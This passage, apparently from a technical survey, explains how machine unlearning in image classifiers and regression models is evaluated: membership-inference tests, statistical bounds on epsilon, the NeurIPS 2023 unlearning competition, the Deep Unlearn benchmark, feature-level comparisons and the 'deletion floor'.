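Before any unlearning, the U-LiRA attack and an averaged attack were each right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two strongest unlearning methods brought the averaged attack below 55%, close to guessing, but U-LiRA was significantly more accurate, so the averaged attack's result overstated the protection. Both unlearning methods also made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data.

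The comparison networks that never trained on the target image had still unlearned other images, so U-LiRA detects traces of the target image but not a general mark that the procedure leaves on every network. The classifiers also had a test accuracy of only 73%, partly because they trained on half the data. It is easier to infer whether a network trained on an image when the network does much better on training data than on new data, so the attack might do less well on stronger classifiers.

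### How many retrained networks does one example need?

Per-example attacks can estimate ε from the definition of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. Take any rule that labels a network "unlearned" or "retrained". Let a be the share of retrained networks that it gets wrong and b the share of unlearned ones. The definition then implies

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\; \ln\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}.$$

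With a = 5%, b = 20% and δ = 0, for example, ε must be at least 2.8.

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates a and b from a limited number of networks. If the rule makes no mistakes on N networks of each kind, none of which the evaluator used to choose the rule, we can be 95% confident that both rates are below about 3.7/N. The table shows the resulting lower bound on ε when δ = 0.

| Networks of each kind | ε that a perfect score establishes |
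|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 128 | 3.5 |
| 512 | 4.9 |
| 1,024 | 5.6 |

Ten retrained networks can't establish an ε above 0.8, even if the unlearned ones are nothing like them.

Showing that the gap is small takes more networks. Suppose unlearning is perfect, and the evaluator checks how often the confidence for one example exceeds its median. To be 95% confident that the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, the evaluator needs

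$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)}{pN}} \le 0.1,$$

where p is the probability of the outcome. For the median, p is one half and N is about 770 of each kind. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, N rises to about 76,000. Setting δ to 0.01 makes this much easier, because it lets the probability of such a rare outcome roughly double.

Testing even 770 unlearned and 770 retrained networks limits ε only for one rule applied to one example, while a formal certificate covers every possible rule. The evaluator can reuse the same networks for every example in the forget set but needs new retrained networks for a different forget set.

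### The NeurIPS competition

The largest public test of this kind was a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, which Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* The 1,121 teams started with a classifier that estimates age from photographs and had to make it forget some of the people in its training data. Each method had to run in about a fifth of the time retraining takes. The organisers ran each method 512 times from one trained network and compared the results with 512 retrained networks.

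For each deleted photograph, they tried many rules based on the network's confidence and kept the largest estimate of ε. Some rules used two thresholds, which can detect cases like the cat and dog example, where the unlearned networks cluster between two groups of retrained ones. Each extra 0.5 in ε halved a photograph's points. The final score also fell if the network became less accurate than a retrained one on retained or test photographs.

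Afterwards, Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top entries with five published methods, using 1,024 networks of each kind and repeating the evaluation up to 20 times. Several entries beat the published methods. The entrants had an advantage because they developed their methods using this score, although the organisers also tuned the published methods on it.

Most of the top entries first damage the network and then repair it by training on the retained data. The entry with the best forgetting score resets the 99% of weights closest to zero. It also lost the most points for accuracy. Resetting that much of a network brings the method closer to retraining, which may be why it forgets well.

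None of the twelve methods matched retraining on every photograph. With this many networks, the largest ε the organisers could measure was about 6, and some photographs came close to that limit for all twelve methods. An ε of 6 means that some outcome is about 400 times as likely under one procedure, unlearning or retraining, as under the other.

Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this, because methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. An accuracy gap can still give a lower bound on ε. Ordinary further training on the retained data left the network 93.6% accurate on the deleted photographs, compared with 85.6% after retraining, so the error rates were 6.4% and 14.4%. The definition of ε also limits the ratio between average error rates, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln(14.4/6.4), or about 0.8.

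The estimates of ε have two weaknesses. They use observed error rates without a margin for sampling error, and the organisers normally chose each rule on the same networks they used to score it. Choosing the rules on separate networks made every method look somewhat better but did not change the ranking.

The largest version of the evaluation needed 20,480 retrained networks. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an approximate method is pointless if checking it takes more computation than retraining, unless one check also holds for later deletions. When they tested the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the top entries still beat the published methods.

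### A benchmark with 18 methods

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Deep Unlearn*. They tested 18 methods on five image datasets and two types of network, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. The forget set was a random tenth of the training data. For each method, they tried 300 settings and then ran the best setting on ten networks with different random starts. The benchmark covered more than 100,000 models.

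Two competition entries performed best across datasets and networks. Masked Small Gradients resets the weights with the smallest combined gradients from the retained and forget sets, and Convolution Transpose transposes the weights in the convolutional layers. Both then train on the retained data. Cadet and colleagues also ran the U-LiRA attack on methods that had already resisted an averaged attack, and these two resisted it as well.

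Simply continuing to train on the retained data was a reliable baseline with the right settings. Gradient ascent consistently performed poorly. The competition's winning entry was less reliable on other datasets and networks than one would expect from its rank.

However, the search favored settings that brought the unlearned network's accuracy on the retained, forgotten and validation data close to a retrained network's. The results therefore show how well the methods can work when the operator already has a retrained network to compare with. An operator without one would have to reuse settings from another deletion and might get worse results.

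The benchmark included two methods related to the posterior-based ones. Influence Unlearning edits the weights using an influence function, and Fisher Forgetting adds noise whose spread depends on the curvature of the loss. Neither is among the three methods that Cadet and colleagues recommend as baselines.

### Damage close to the forget set

Average accuracy on retained and test data can also hide errors, because unlearning does not affect all examples equally. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression. The extra error on a retained example, compared with retraining, grows with the square of the inner product between its features and those of the deleted example. When they removed the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier, accuracy fell most for the digits that the network represented most like a 9.

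Dolgova and Stich studied a simplified model trained on the retained data and on random labels for the forget set. Its predictions matched those of a retrained model on every retained example, but could still differ on new inputs that resembled the deleted ones. Evaluators should therefore test inputs similar to the forget set separately.

Their own method replaces the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained only on retained examples near the forget set. When part of a class was deleted from CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, this brought predictions much closer to those of a retrained network, especially for inputs near the forget set.

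### Equal predictions from different features

As Yong and colleagues proved, two networks can also agree on every prediction and still use different features. A study from November 2026 found that the difference can matter as soon as someone trains the network further. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, write a network as a feature vector φ(x) followed by a linear head W. A gradient step on the head for example x_i changes the prediction for x_j by

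$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big)\,g_i,$$

where η is the step size and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. If two networks start with equal predictions, g_i is the same for both. They stay equal after every such step only if all the inner products φ(x_i) · φ(x_j) are the same too.

For example, one network could have a feature of 1 and a head weight of 2, while another has a feature of 2 and a head weight of 1. Both predict 2. If the correct answer is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the head weight changes the first prediction to 1.8 and the second to 1.2.

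Deletion can even require a network to learn a new feature. Dolgova and colleagues construct data in which an easy shortcut predicts every label. A second pattern predicts the correct label in the retained set and the opposite label in the forget set. The forget set can be arbitrarily small, but the second pattern is strong enough there to cancel its effect in the retained set, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A network retrained without the forget set comes to rely on the second pattern instead.

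Training on random labels for the forget set doesn't reproduce this switch, even when combined with training on the retained data. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the new feature, whereas under retraining this ratio falls towards zero. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance, but it can take almost as long as retraining. These results come from a model with only three inputs, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

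The researchers used a small vision transformer and removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. To compare features, they trained 20 networks of each kind and looked for patterns of activity in the last hidden layer that recurred across them. They then measured how much of the retrained networks' feature strength had no close match in the unlearned networks.

The table shows six of the eight methods. The last two columns cover a new task, recognising 102 kinds of flowers. For this task, the researchers froze each network and trained only a new head. Zero missing features means every retrained feature has a close match.

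| Network | Accuracy on deleted images | Test accuracy | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0 | 90.3% |
| Influence Unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.7% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| Saliency Unlearning | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Further training | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.4% |
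| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Random labels brought accuracy on the deleted images almost exactly to the retrained value, but lowered accuracy on flowers by 15 percentage points. Influence Unlearning barely changed the network. It failed completely on the deleted images and did well on flowers only because the original network's features were already good for that task.

Near-zero accuracy on the deleted images is also easy to produce. When Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head on only the retained classes, every method, including Influence Unlearning, scored 0%. A head trained without a class's label won't predict that class, whatever information the underlying features contain.

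To check what remained of the deleted images after unlearning, a new head was trained on the retained data and half of the deleted images, then tested on all the deleted images. Representation Unlearning had come closest to retraining on the ordinary accuracies, but its features on the deleted images differed most from the retrained network's, and it had one of the largest accuracy gaps in this test.

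The researchers also changed the features directly, because these correlations don't prove that the features cause the gaps. For Saliency Unlearning, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on the new tasks, while adding random ones did not.

An evaluator needs several retrained networks for this comparison because they can differ widely from each other. With another type of network, a ResNet-56, one unlearned network was about as similar to a retrained network as two retrained networks were to each other.

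### The error that retraining leaves

A network retrained without a whole class gets every example of that class wrong, but when only individual examples are deleted, the correct result may be a small error on them, as in a retrained network. In September 2026, Polat, Kurban and colleagues introduced the term "deletion floor" for the average loss of retrained models on a deleted example, in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*.

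In the four-measurement example, deleting the 10 moves the mean from 3.2 to 1.5, so the squared error on the 10 should rise from 46 to 72. If the operator deletes the 3 instead, retraining gives a mean of 3.25 and a squared error of 0.06 on the 3. A method that raised that error to 5 might appear to have forgotten the 3 well, but its result would be far from that of retraining.

For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the operator can calculate the floor without retraining. The retrained model's error on a deleted example is the current model's error divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage with the penalty included. For the example with value 10, h is 1/5 and the current error is 6.8, so the retrained model's error is 8.5, which matches its prediction of 1.5.

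Similar examples in the retained set keep the error on a deleted point low. Polat and colleagues generated data with 90 families of nearly identical points. When they deleted a point that had no relatives, the median squared error on it was 33% of the model's average on test data. With one relative left in the training data, it was 4%, and with 15 relatives, 2%.

The floor also limits how much a method can raise the loss while staying close to retraining. With δ = 0, the average loss after unlearning can be at most e^ε times the floor. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and the floor is 0.1, a method that raises the loss to 0.5 must have an ε of at least ln 5, or about 1.6. An unlearned network's being less accurate than a retrained one is therefore evidence against a match. Lower accuracy can also harm privacy, because a network that does unusually badly on one person's photograph reveals that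 someone asked to have the photograph deleted.

Polat and colleagues tested several methods on a ridge regression that predicts the formation energy of crystals. They deleted 200 records, one at a time. The table gives median ratios.

| Method | Error on the deleted record, relative to retraining | Test error, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No change | 0.93 | 1.00 |
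| Newton step | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.65 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.08 | 1.08 |

Gradient ascent raised the error on the deleted records most and was the furthest from retraining. The unchanged model was much closer, because one record among 35,476 has little effect. An evaluation should therefore always include the unchanged model, since a method can look accurate by changing almost nothing.

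A record can have a low floor and still have influenced the model. A more flexible model than this one had a lower floor for 132 of the 200 records, but its prediction changed more after deletion for 172 of the 200. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how wrong the retrained model is and how far its prediction moved. These results come from ridge regression. In a neural network, the floor is an average over many retrained networks, so estimating it again requires training them.

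### Which tests have posterior-based methods faced?

The experiments on posterior-based methods mostly used the weaker tests.

| Method | Comparison with retraining |
|---|---|
| Variational unlearning | KL between parameters and between predictions, matching answers on test images |
| Laplace unlearning | Plots of predictions |
| Reweighted samples (MCU) | Accuracy |
| Shifted MCMC samples | Accuracy, class probabilities, averaged membership inference, an unreliable estimate of KL between weights |
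| Langevin unlearning | A certificate and accuracy, for logistic regression |
| Influence Unlearning | Accuracy, averaged membership inference, features |

Of the experiments here, only the variational ones measured divergence between parameter distributions directly, and their reference was another variational fit. Influence Unlearning, which edits a single network without storing a posterior, is the only method in the table that the feature study covered. Hayes and colleagues, the competition's organisers, and Cadet and colleagues did not analyse the other five methods, so these evaluations provide no per-example estimate of ε for them.

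Such a test would suit posterior-based methods, because a sampler produces many networks in one run. The evaluator could compare the unlearned samples' confidence on an example with that of samples from the retrained posterior. But successive samples from one chain resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent networks. Even if the 720 samples that Izmailov and colleagues drew were independent, they would fall just short of the 770 needed to limit ε to 0.1 for one rule and one example.
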